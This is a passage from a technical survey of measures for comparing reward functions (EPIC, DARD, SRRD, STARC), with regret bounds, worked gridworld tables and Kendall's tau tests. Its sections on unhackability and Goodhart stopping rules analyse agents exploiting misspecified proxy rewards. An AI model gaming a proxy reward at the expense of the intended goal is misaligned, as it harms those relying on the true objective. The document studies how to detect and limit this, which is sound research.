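Here ‖R‖₂ is the typical size of the true rewards, measured as the square root of their average square. The constant K limits how much more likely any transition can be under either of the two optimal policies, at any time step, than under the coverage distribution. If coverage is uniform, K is at most the number of transitions, |S|²|A|, in any environment.

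The proof extends the argument for numerically close rewards, which gave a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) when two rewards never differ by more than ε. EPIC measures an average difference instead, and the agent might spend all its time on the transitions where the difference is largest, which is why K appears. The 16 is the product of three factors:

- 2, because the distance is half the typical difference between the two canonical forms after rescaling;
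- 2, because the argument replaces one reward with the other twice;
- 4, because the canonical form has four terms, none of which is typically larger than R.

In the two-room example with two actions, there are eight transitions, so K is at most 8. The typical size of R is 0.5 and 1/(1 − γ) is 10, which makes the bound 640D. The true reward can be 1 at most every second step, so no agent in any environment can lose more than 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.3, and the bound is vacuous when it exceeds this value.

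| Candidate | EPIC distance | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|
| R plus 0.001 for staying in room 2 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| R plus 0.01 for staying in room 2 | 0.01 | 6.4 |
| 1 for going from room 2 to room 1 | 0.10 | 64 |
| −R | 1 | 640 |

Only the first row gives an informative bound. An error of 0.01 on one kind of move already makes EPIC's bound vacuous, even though the simpler bound for close rewards limits the regret to 0.2 in that case. EPIC's bound is useful mainly when shaping or scaling hides the similarity between two rewards. For example, if a designer added the same error of 0.001 to R′, the simpler bound would be useless because it would depend on the differences between 1 and 10 and between 0 and −10.

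The candidate in the third row shows that a reward function at a distance of only 0.10 can still have a serious fault. Suppose the door between the rooms opens only from room 1, so the agent can never return. Under R, the agent should go through and earn 1. Under the candidate, the agent cannot earn any reward, so it may stay in room 1 forever, which gives a normalised regret of 1.

The bound weakens quickly as environments grow. The grid with eleven squares and four actions has 484 transitions, counting impossible ones, and the typical size of its rewards over all of them is about 0.39, which makes the bound about 30,000 times the distance. Regret cannot exceed 2 if the agent receives no further reward after reaching the goal or the fire, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.00007. Even the more precise estimates that Gleave and colleagues made on their toy task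 had confidence intervals about 0.002 wide on average.

A narrower coverage distribution gives a smaller K. Counting only the 44 square-action pairs in the open grid, each with its actual outcome, reduces K from 484 to 44, but the guarantee then covers only environments where the agent's moves have those outcomes. Even with K = 1 and rewards all of the same size, the bound would be smaller than the largest possible loss only for distances below 1/8.

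For continuous states and actions, such as a robot's position and speed, Gleave and colleagues assume that neither reward changes faster than a fixed rate. Otherwise, two rewards could differ greatly on a path too thin to affect the average. The bound also includes an extra term for how far the agent's transitions lie from the coverage distribution. That term remains even when the EPIC distance is zero, but they prove separately that regret still shrinks to zero with the EPIC distance if the coverage distribution gives enough weight to every region.

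### What EPIC establishes about universality

If the coverage distribution gives every transition some probability and the EPIC distance between the true reward and the candidate is zero, their canonical forms match on every transition, apart from scale and perhaps a constant. Each canonical form is a shaped version of its reward, so the candidate differs from the true reward only by positive scaling and potential shaping. The candidate therefore satisfies the strong form of universal optimality over every transition function and starting distribution. The one exception is a true reward that consists only of shaping, for which every policy is optimal and the correlation is undefined.

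The result requires full coverage. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that differs from the true reward only near a spot agents rarely visit. When the coverage came from an expert's behaviour, the EPIC distance between the two rewards was close to zero.

A distance of zero is sufficient for universal optimality but not necessary. The two lever rewards with red and blue rooms rank all policies the same way in every environment, but their EPIC distance is positive because neither scaling nor shaping turns one into the other. A positive distance is therefore a reason to look for an environment where the candidate fails, but it does not prove that one exists.

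Gleave and colleagues give a different reason why EPIC cannot guarantee a minimum regret. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return, so regret is zero however much the rewards differ. No distance can therefore guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. Some distance might still guarantee one in the worst environment of the class, but the lever rewards rule that out for EPIC.

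A positive distance can still reveal a difference that testing would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. When moves always succeed, both rewards have the same optimal policy, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. When the agent can slip, the best policy under Cliff detours along the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling off the cliff and losing 4.

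If a candidate's distance is small but positive, the regret bound implies that the candidate is universally effective at a stated tolerance. In the two-room example, the first candidate in the table above is universally effective at a tolerance of 0.63 if we measure regret in units of true reward.

### The objection to EPIC's measure of regret

Skalse and colleagues object that the bound does not limit normalised regret, because the typical size of the rewards over all transitions can be far larger than the gap between an environment's best and worst returns.

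The problem arises with the same candidate, which adds 0.001 for staying in room 2, if the agent starts in room 2 and can either stay or go to room 1. In room 1, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning at each step, whatever it does. Under the true reward, staying is worth nothing and leaving is worth about 0.009. Under the candidate, staying earns 0.001 per step, for a total of 0.01, which is slightly more than leaving is worth, so the agent stays. Its normalised regret is 1, although its loss of 0.009 is far below the bound of 0.63. A smaller error would not solve the problem, because the agent would still stay if the chance of returning were small enough.

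This objection is sound if the user cares about normalised regret, but it would apply to any distance that covers such a wide class of environments. As the one-choice environments showed, normalised regret is all-or-nothing over such a class, so a distance that bounded it in every environment could only separate universally optimal candidates from the rest. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring distance relative to one environment.

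EPIC keeps a guarantee that applies to all environments at once, which is useful when a unit of reward has the same importance everywhere.

Skalse and colleagues also object that the bound covers only optimal policies, which real learners rarely reach. But the same argument extends to policies that aren't optimal. If the agent switches to a policy that is at least as good under the candidate reward, the true return can fall by no more than the bound, as long as K is large enough for both policies. With uniform coverage, K = |S|²|A| is large enough for all policies.

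A third complaint is that EPIC removes shaping but not S′-redistribution, so it can assign a large distance to two rewards with identical expected returns in a known environment. This is a fault when comparing rewards only in that environment, but usually an advantage when comparing them across environments. A redistribution that is harmless under one transition function can change the best policy under another, as it did when the slippery grid dried out.

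### DARD: leaving out transitions that cannot happen

Canonicalisation requires rewards for transitions between arbitrary states. This is no problem for a formula written by hand, but a learned reward may give almost any number for a transition unlike those in its training data. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment:

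C_T(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. DARD then uses the same correlation and square root as EPIC. Shaping still cancels because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the last term, the transition from S′ to S″ may still be impossible, because S″ was chosen as a state reachable from s′, not from S′, but both states are close to where the agent was.

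The cancellation works even with a poor model, so two rewards that differ only by shaping and scale still have a DARD distance of zero. For other pairs, Wulfe and colleagues explain that a model that predicts impossible transitions can make two rewards look different when they agree on every possible transition, and a model that omits real transitions can make different rewards look the same. For example, a driving model trained on ordinary traffic may never predict a collision. Two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions could then look the same, unless the recorded data contain a collision.

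DARD is also unreliable when all the transitions near a state have almost the same reward, because subtracting the nearby rewards then leaves mostly noise. This happens when a robot's time steps are very short.

DARD's main drawback is that it is less general than EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues assume that the environment will work much the same way after deployment, which is reasonable for the physics of a robot arm but not for a building whose doors may open or close. In the closed grid, no move leads into the goal, so a candidate that gives −1000 for the goal and is otherwise correct has a DARD distance of zero there if the recorded moves also come from the closed grid. When the passage opens, an agent that optimises this candidate stays away from the goal, and its normalised regret is 0.47. EPIC with uniform coverage would detect the error because it evaluates moves into the goal even when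 they are impossible.

DARD also lacks a regret bound, as Skalse and colleagues note. EPIC's proof does not apply to DARD, because the last term of DARD's formula depends on both s and s′ in a way that potential shaping cannot. The transformed reward may therefore rank policies differently from the original.

### SRRD: working with missing transitions

Sometimes researchers have only a table of recorded transitions and their rewards, and cannot compute the reward for any other transition. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) studies this case. A ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time in four directions can make fewer than 400 transitions. EPIC's sample-based formula still divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so the missing rewards distort the averages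 and the shaping no longer cancels.

They illustrate this with eight states, one action and a constant reward of 1, to which they add random potentials between -20 and 20. Over 1,000 simulations, they compute the canonical value of one transition, which should always be zero. It is zero when all transitions are present, but its standard deviation is 2.84 when about 33% are missing and 7.36 when about 77% are missing.

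Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) starts from averages over states that actually follow one another in the data. Let S₁ be the states that follow s′, S₂ those that follow s, S₃ all the states where recorded transitions begin, and S₄ the states that follow S₃. Replacing EPIC's averages with these leaves some shaping behind:

γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)

SRRD removes it with four further terms, one for each potential. They use S₅, the states that follow S₁, and S₆, the states that follow S₂:

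C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

The new terms introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but each appears twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. Most of the terms use transitions that the data are likely to contain. The last two terms pair states that need not follow each other, but some of these pairs do, because S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄.

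Nyanhongo and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the shaping that remains when data are missing. The theorem bounds the ratio of this remaining shaping to the largest value that the canonical reward could have without shaping. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the upper bound is M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The theorem assumes that the two rewards are equivalent, that both samples contain the same transitions, and that almost no transitions between successive states are missing.

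The comparison makes SRRD look somewhat better than it is, because the largest possible canonical value grows with the number of terms, and SRRD has eight where the others have four. The limits are also loose. With potentials of 20 and rewards of 1, they are about 6.7, 13.3 and 20, so even under SRRD's limit the leftover shaping could be much larger than the rewards. SRRD also needs more computation. With batches of 32,768, EPIC would need about a billion evaluations, while SRRD or DARD would need about 35 trillion.

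Nyanhongo and colleagues prove that regret goes to zero as the SRRD distance does, but their method compares two reward samples only on the transitions they share. If both samples come from the closed grid, neither contains a move into the goal, so SRRD misses the candidate's −1000, as DARD does and as EPIC would with only those samples. EPIC's generality across environments depends on evaluating both rewards on unobserved transitions, where a learned reward is least reliable.

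## STARC: a distance tied to the policy ordering

EPIC compares rewards without using a transition function. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), by Skalse and colleagues, instead fixes one environment and measures how differently two rewards rank policies there. The distance is zero exactly when the two policy orderings are the same.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

STARC is a family of distances, all computed in three steps:

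1. Canonicalise. A linear function c maps each reward to a standard representative. Two rewards get the same representative exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, which moves reward between next states without changing its expected value.
2. Normalise. Divide the representative by its size, so that scale no longer matters. If the representative is zero everywhere, leave it as it is.
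3. Measure. Take the distance between the two results.

Each step can be done in more than one way. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the L2 length for the second step and half the L2 distance for the third, which gives a number from 0 to 1. The distances below use the same choices unless stated otherwise.

For the first step, Skalse and colleagues propose a formula they call Value-Adjusted Levelling. Choose any policy π, such as acting at random, and use it for both rewards. Let V^π(s) be the expected return from state s under R when the agent follows π. Then

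c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′) − V^π(s)]

where S′ is drawn from the transition function for s and a. The result is the advantage of action a over the average behaviour of π in that state. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S′) − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers V^π by Φ in every state, so the changes cancel. Redistribution has no effect because the formula only uses expected rewards.

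For example, an agent chooses once between going to a goal, waiting and walking into a fire, and then the run ends. The candidate R̂ wrongly gives +0.5 for the fire. The policy π chooses at random, so its value is 0 under R and 0.5 under R̂.

| | Goal | Wait | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward R | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Candidate R̂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R after step 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| R̂ after step 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
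| R after step 2 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| R̂ after step 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

The last two rows are a distance of 1 apart, and half of that is 0.5.

In a large environment, researchers can estimate V^π with standard learning methods and sample the next states, so they need neither a formula for the transition function nor an optimal agent. Skalse and colleagues add that V^π could come from a different environment where it is easier to compute. This is safe only for removing shaping, because two rewards that differ by a redistribution in one environment can have different values of V^π in another, and would then get different representatives.

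### The angle between two rewards

A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by the policy's discounted transition counts. We can therefore picture a policy as a point whose coordinates are these counts, and a reward as an arrow along which the return increases. The points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each of its corners is a deterministic policy.

The polytope has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. With eleven states and four actions, a reward has 484 coordinates, but if the agent can reach every state, the policies vary in only 33 independent directions. Shaping and redistribution span the other 451. Canonicalisation removes the part of the reward vector that has no effect on the ranking, and normalisation gives all the vectors the same length, so two rewards then differ only by the angle between their vectors. Skalse and colleagues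 show that every STARC distance equals this angle up to constant factors.

In the example with the fire, the polytope is a triangle with corners at goal, wait and fire, and the two arrows are 60 degrees apart. Always walking into the fire has a candidate return of 0.5, and so does going to the goal half the time and waiting otherwise. Mixtures of these two policies form a line in the triangle along which the candidate return stays at 0.5, while the true return falls from 0.5 to −1 at the fire. An agent could move along this line to the fire without losing any candidate return, but it would lose 1.5 of the 2 units between the best and worst true returns.

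### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance d. It is sound if a small distance guarantees a small loss. Formally, there must be a constant U such that, for every pair of rewards and every pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁),

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

The left side is the true return lost when the agent switches from π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under the candidate reward R̂. If π₁ is optimal for R and π₂ is optimal for R̂, this loss is the regret of an agent that optimises R̂.

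The distance is complete if a large value means that a large loss is possible. There must be a positive constant L such that every pair of rewards has some pair of policies with Ĵ(π₂) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) and

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≥ L · (max J − min J) · d(R, R̂)

Two rewards under which all policies tie must also have a distance of zero.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. They prove soundness by applying the argument for numerically close rewards to the standardised rewards. For completeness, they find a line, like the one in the triangle, along which the candidate return stays the same while the true return falls.

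The table below varies the candidate's reward for the fire and keeps its other rewards at 1 for the goal and 0 for waiting. The last column gives the largest loss in true return from switching policies without lowering the candidate return, divided by the gap of 2 between the best and worst true returns.

| Candidate's reward for the fire | Best choice under the candidate | STARC distance | Largest normalised loss |
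|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | goal | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | goal | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | goal | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | goal | 0.70 | 0.995 |
| 1.01 | fire | 0.71 | 1 |

Below the first row, the loss is always between 1.4 and 2 times the distance.

Any other distance that is both sound and complete agrees with STARC up to constant factors. Let W be the largest normalised loss for a pair of rewards. If d₁ is complete and d₂ is sound, then L₁d₁ ≤ W ≤ U₂d₂, so d₁ is at most U₂/L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two distances gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between rewards.

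The theorem's constants can be very large. For example, an agent might normally start in a room where it can gain or lose 1, but once in a billion runs start in a vault where it can gain or lose 1,000. Suppose the candidate reward function is correct in the vault but wrong in the room. The large values in the vault dominate the standardised rewards, so the distance is only about 0.001, yet an agent that optimises the candidate has a normalised regret of almost 1. The theorem still holds, but only with a U of about 1,000 or more.

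A different choice in the second step solves this problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that the gap between the best and worst returns is a valid measure of a reward's size. If we divide by this gap and take the largest difference on any transition as the distance, their proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ) in every environment. The constant L can still be tiny. If the candidate were wrong only about the vault, this distance could be large even though the agent would lose almost nothing on average.

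### One transition function at a time

Every STARC distance is defined for a particular environment, and the same two rewards can be identical in one environment and opposite in another. For example, an agent chooses between actions a and b, and the episode then ends. Action a leads to state s₁ or state s₂. The first reward gives 1 for reaching s₁ through a, the second gives 1 for reaching s₂ through a, and both give 0.3 for b.

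| Chance that a leads to s₁ | Value of a, first reward | Value of a, second reward | Value of b | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

If a leads to each state half the time, the two rewards differ only by redistribution, and the distance is 0. If a always leads to s₁, the first reward favours a and the second favours b. After canonicalisation with a random policy, the values for a and b are 0.35 and −0.35 under the first reward, and −0.15 and 0.15 under the second. Normalisation makes the two rewards opposites, so the distance is 1. If a leads to s₁ with probability 0.7, the two actions tie under the second reward. Its representative is then zero, so its distance from any reward with a nonzero representative is 0.5, half the maximum.

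Skalse and colleagues do not consider the dependence on the transition function a meaningful limitation, because an engineer who wants to use a reward in a new environment can compute the distance with that environment's transition function. This works if the engineer knows the environment in advance or can at least sample from it. A claim about every environment in a class requires some way to combine the distances from the individual environments.

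One way to compare two rewards across a class of environments is to take the largest STARC distance between them in any of those environments. This distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies alike in every environment of the class, and the candidate is then universally optimal in the strong form. It is therefore zero for the two lever rewards, unlike their EPIC distance. If the largest distance is D, measured with the version of STARC for which U = 2/(1 − γ), the candidate is universally effective at a tolerance of 2D/(1 − γ) in normalised regret.

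In a very wide class of environments, however, the largest distance is either 0 or 1, as normalised regret was. Take two non-constant rewards that depend only on the state the agent enters. Unless they differ only by positive scaling and an added constant, the earlier construction with lotteries gives an environment where the agent's only choice is between two options that the rewards rank in opposite ways. The distance in that environment is 1, however small the original difference between the rewards.

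The other way is to average the distance over environments sampled from the class. If the probability that a leads to s₁ is sampled uniformly from 0 to 1, the two rewards are opposites in the 60% of environments where it is below 0.3 or above 0.7, and equivalent in the rest, so the average distance is 0.6 and the largest is 1. If the sampling favours probabilities near one half, so that only 5% of environments fall in those outer ranges, the average drops to 0.05 but the largest distance is still 1. The average is the distance to expect if future environments resemble the sampled ones, but a claim about every environment in the class needs the largest distance, which a finite sample may miss.

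### Whether to require the same ordering of all policies

STARC counts every disagreement between two rankings, including those about policies far from optimal. In the table that varies the reward for the fire, the distance reaches 0.70 before the candidate's best choice changes. Whether such a candidate should count as nearly right or badly wrong depends on how an agent will optimise it.

The main reason to compare the full policy ordering is that training rarely reaches the optimum. Suppose the candidate reward gives 0.5 for the fire, and a partly trained agent goes to the goal 40% of the time and otherwise waits. Its return is 0.4 under both rewards. If the learning algorithm next tries a policy that always walks into the fire, the candidate return rises to 0.5 and the true return falls to −1. The candidate's optimal policy is also optimal under the true reward, but an agent that stops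 improving at this point always walks into the fire. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar point with a chess program that already plays well, which may get worse as it optimises a reward for winning pieces.

Comparing only optimal policies would also be unstable. Raising the candidate's reward for the fire from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the normalised regret of an optimal agent from 0 to 1, but raises the STARC distance only from 0.70 to 0.71. The distance of 0.70 describes the first candidate better than the regret of 0 does, because a small error in that reward would lead to disaster.

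However, in an environment small enough for a computer to find the optimal policy exactly, disagreements about the order of the other policies have no effect on what the agent does. The two rewards for the building with a storeroom can have a positive STARC distance even though they differ only in penalties that an optimal agent never incurs.

It might seem possible to relax the demand a little, by allowing the candidate to ignore some distinctions as long as it never reverses one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, examine this idea. They call two rewards hackable in a given environment if there are policies π and π′ with

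J(π) < J(π′) and Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. Policies that tie under one reward may differ under the other, but improving a policy under one reward never makes it worse under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each clean room. A candidate reward that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot must choose one of the eight possible sets of rooms. A candidate that gives a reward only for the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

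The first candidate also fails once the robot can choose at random. Compare these two plans:

| Plan | Candidate return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Clean the attic, and the bedroom with probability 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The second plan is better under the candidate and worse under the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that, in any environment, two rewards avoid such reversals over all policies, including stochastic ones, only if they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Rewards that avoid these reversals are called unhackable. The theorem holds because each reward divides the polytope into layers of equal return, and if the layers of the two rewards are not parallel, the rewards rank some pair of points inside the polytope in opposite orders.

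The theorem still applies when only good policies are considered. It covers the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the optimum, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. In the fire example, among agents that go to the goal 99% of the time, the candidate gives a higher return to those that spend the remaining 1% in the fire than to those that wait.

If the agent can use only a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic ones, there is always an unhackable candidate reward that is not equivalent to the true reward and does not value all policies equally. The proof changes the true reward gradually until the order of two policies reverses. Just before that happens, the two policies tie, and the reward at that point makes them equal without reversing any pair. Even so, there may be little room to simplify the true reward. For an environment with two states and two actions,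 Skalse, Howe and colleagues list the 12 strict orderings of the four deterministic policies that a reward can produce. In each ordering, only one particular pair of policies can be made equal without making all four equal.

So if two rewards have a positive STARC distance and neither is indifferent between all policies, they are hackable in that environment. But an agent may not find the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders, and the loss may be small. For the agents that go to the goal 99% of the time, the loss from the reversal is only 0.01. Skalse, Howe and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts complicated behaviour that is excellent by the true reward and poor by the candidate, even though an agent is unlikely to discover it. For example, they say, an agent learning to wash dishes will not solve climate change on the way. They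 suggest ignoring reversals with a loss below some threshold, or weighting reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. STARC already does something like the first, since it grows with the largest loss.

The full ordering also matters for a reward that has to work in many environments, because the best option may become unavailable, as in the closed grid. If the way to the goal is blocked, the agent has to choose between waiting and the fire, and the STARC distance for the candidate that gives 0.5 for the fire rises from 0.5 to 1. Two rewards that rank all policies alike in one environment will still agree after some policies become impossible, provided the remaining ones have the same results as before. They may disagree if an action starts to have different results, as with states s₁ and s₂.

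### Limiting how far to optimise a candidate

Researchers who know roughly how far a candidate is from the true reward can decide how hard to optimise the candidate. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. In reinforcement learning, this means that as the candidate return increases, the true return first rises and then falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the angle between the two arrows to calculate a safe stopping point.

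The candidate that gives outcomes A, B and C the values 0.9, 1 and 0 instead of their true values 1, 0.9 and 0 behaves in this way. Suppose an agent starts by choosing at random and always changes its policy in the direction that raises the candidate return fastest. At first it mainly lowers the probability of C, and the true return rises from 0.63 to 0.95. When that probability reaches zero, the policy is on a face of the polytope and must change direction. The agent can then raise the candidate return only by replacing A with B, which lowers the true return to 0.9.

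Karwowski and colleagues prove when a change of policy is safe. Let θ be the largest angle that the researchers consider possible between the candidate and the true reward. Moving from π₁ to π₂ cannot lower the return under any reward within that angle if

(Ĵ(π₂) − Ĵ(π₁)) / ‖n₂ − n₁‖ ≥ sin θ · ‖R̂‖

Here n₁ and n₂ are the points for the two policies, and ‖R̂‖ is the length of the candidate's arrow within the polytope's dimensions. The left side is the gain in candidate return per unit of change in behaviour. If it is smaller than the right side, return falls under some possible true reward. When these gains shrink during training, stopping at the first step that fails the test gives the policy with the highest worst-case return of any reached along the way.

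In the example, the angle is about 10 degrees and the right side is 0.14. Giving up C gains 0.78 per unit, which passes the test, but replacing A with B gains only 0.07, which fails. The agent therefore stops at a true return of 0.95, which is better than the 0.9 it would have reached by optimising the candidate fully.

The rule is pessimistic, and with a larger angle it can sacrifice much of the true return. For the candidate that gives 0.5 for the fire, the angle is 60 degrees. The agent first learns to stop waiting, and the rule ends training when the agent goes to the goal two thirds of the time and into the fire one third of the time. Its true return is then 0.33, although further training would have raised it to 1. The rule stops there because another reward, also 60 degrees from the candidate, ranks the fire first, the goal second and waiting last. Researchers cannot tell from the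 angle alone which of the two is the true reward. In tests by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every fall in true return, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment.

The guarantee also fails if the true angle is larger than θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning method and the amount of data, or from expert judgements. Such an estimate holds for only one transition function. For example, if action a leads to s₁ and s₂ half the time each, the angle between the reward for reaching s₁ and the reward for reaching s₂ is 0 degrees, so the rule would allow unlimited optimisation. If a always leads to s₁, the angle is 180 degrees, and any policy change that increases one reward decreases the other.

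## Testing over sampled environments with regret and Kendall's tau

The STARC distance and the stopping rule each apply to a single transition function. To judge a candidate over a class of environments, researchers can sample environments from the class at random, compare the two rewards in each one and see how the results vary. Sampling is unnecessary if both rewards depend only on the state the agent enters and the class contains every transition function, because it is then enough to check whether one reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. But a learned reward almost never meets this condition exactly, and engineers usually care about a narrower class, such as the floor plans a cleaning robot may encounter. They need to know how often the candidate fails in that class and how much it loses when it does.

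### The procedure

The test compares a candidate with a known true reward:

1. Fix the states, the actions, the discount factor and a probability distribution over environments.
2. Draw an environment, meaning a transition function and a starting distribution.
3. Compute an optimal policy for each reward, and the worst policy under the true reward.
4. Score the candidate's optimal policy by the true reward and compute its normalised regret.
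5. Compare the optimal actions under the two rewards in every state that an optimal agent can reach.
6. Draw n policies, compute the expected return of each under both rewards, and compare the two rankings.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for N environments. Report the average, the worst result and the share of failures.

In a small environment, researchers can do all of this exactly. In a large one, they have to train agents in step 3, so the regret depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward.

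Step 4 must handle ties carefully, because both standards apply to every policy that is optimal for the candidate. One solution is to allow only actions that are optimal for the candidate, then find the policy with the lowest true return that uses only those actions. The all-zero reward then gets a normalised regret of 1 in every environment where policies differ in true return, instead of a value that depends on how the software breaks ties.

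Each comparison bears on a different claim:

| Comparison | Claim | What refutes the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Universal effectiveness at tolerance δ | A regret above δ |
| Overlap of optimal policies | Universal optimality | A policy that is optimal for the candidate but not for the true reward (in the strong form, also the reverse) |
| Kendall's tau | Same policy ordering | A value below 1 |

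*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that two rewards can have the same optimal policies but order the other policies differently. A tau below 1 is therefore no evidence against universal optimality.

Random transition probabilities simplify the overlap test. If the reward depends only on the state and is not constant, exact ties for the best policy have probability zero. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves this by treating the difference in return between two policies as a function of the transition probabilities. This function is analytic, so its zeros take up no volume unless it is zero everywhere. Step 5 therefore reduces to checking whether two policies are the same. This test is harsh because a candidate fails whenever it picks the slightly worse of two nearly tied policies,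 however little return the agent loses.

### Regret in a hundred random environments

Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, used this design to test learned rewards. They studied experts who share one reward but have different discount factors. For each of three small tasks, they generated 100 random environments, each with its own random discount factor, found the optimal policies for the true and the learned reward in each, and averaged this loss:

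(best true return − true return under the learned reward's policy) / best true return

On a task where the agent walks near a cliff, the learned rewards caused no loss. On a task with a small reward in one corner and a large one in another, the average loss was about 4% for both algorithms tested. For one algorithm the standard deviation was 11.7%, three times the mean, which suggests that a few environments accounted for most of the loss.

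The test also revealed flaws in rewards that looked perfect in the original environment. In a toy task, Yao and colleagues gave the learner demonstrations from only two of the three experts. For every pair of discount factors they tried, some reward reproduced the behaviour of both experts exactly. About 40% of these rewards had an average loss above 0.5 in the random environments.

Dividing by the best return can make a loss appear negative when returns are negative. In the task with two corners, each move costs 2 until the agent reaches a corner. With γ = 0.5, an agent three moves from the small reward of 2, and too far from the large one, can earn at most −2 − 1 + 0.5 = −2.5. An agent that never reaches a corner earns −4. Its loss is 1.5, but dividing by −2.5 gives −0.6, and such negative values cancel losses elsewhere in the average. Its normalised regret would be 1, since no policy does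 worse.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, measure the same kind of loss for an estimate that keeps changing. In their setting, a predictor watches someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a user of a film recommender, and revises its estimate of the person's reward R after each action. In an environment with a single state, the best-response distance after T rounds is

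D = [R(a*) − R(a₁)] + [R(a*) − R(a₂)] + … + [R(a*) − R(a_T)]

where a* is the best action and a₁, a₂ and so on are the actions that the successive estimates recommend. If three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the estimates recommend the second action for three rounds and the first one from then on, the distance is 0.3. With more states, the formula compares the total true reward of the best policy with that of the recommended ones. A finished candidate recommends the same thing in every round, so its distance is the regret added up over the rounds.

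Abdel Sadek and colleagues rank best-response distance as the weakest of their measures because it only requires the estimate to pick the right action. They prove that even a crude estimate scores well on it, such as a reward that is positive only for the action the person took in the previous round. If the person's regret after T rounds is at most f(T), this estimate's distance is at most 1 + f(T). Under the same assumption, no method can guarantee that its estimated values approach the true ones. The crude estimate only records what the person does in one environment, like the stored advantage in the corridor whose goal moved. Best-response distance tests universal effectiveness only if researchers compute it for one fixed estimate in many environments.

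### Kendall's tau

Regret depends on one policy in each environment. To compare whole rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of policies. A pair is concordant if both rewards put the same policy ahead and discordant if they put different ones ahead. With P concordant and Q discordant pairs among n policies,

τ = (P − Q) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means that 75% of the pairs are in the right order. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) uses tau to check whether a learned reward correctly ranks the moments within a robot's run, whereas here the reward ranks policies.

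The table shows Kendall's tau computed over five policies in the open grid. Both candidate reward functions are correct except for the fire's reward, which one sets to +0.5 and the other to 0.

| Policy | True return | Return with +0.5 for the fire | Return with 0 for the fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in five moves | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| Goal in seven moves | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
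| Fire in six moves | −0.590 | 0.295 | 0 |
| Fire in four moves | −0.729 | 0.365 | 0 |

The first candidate reverses the order of the last three policies. That makes three discordant pairs and seven concordant ones, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4, although the candidate's regret in this grid is 0.

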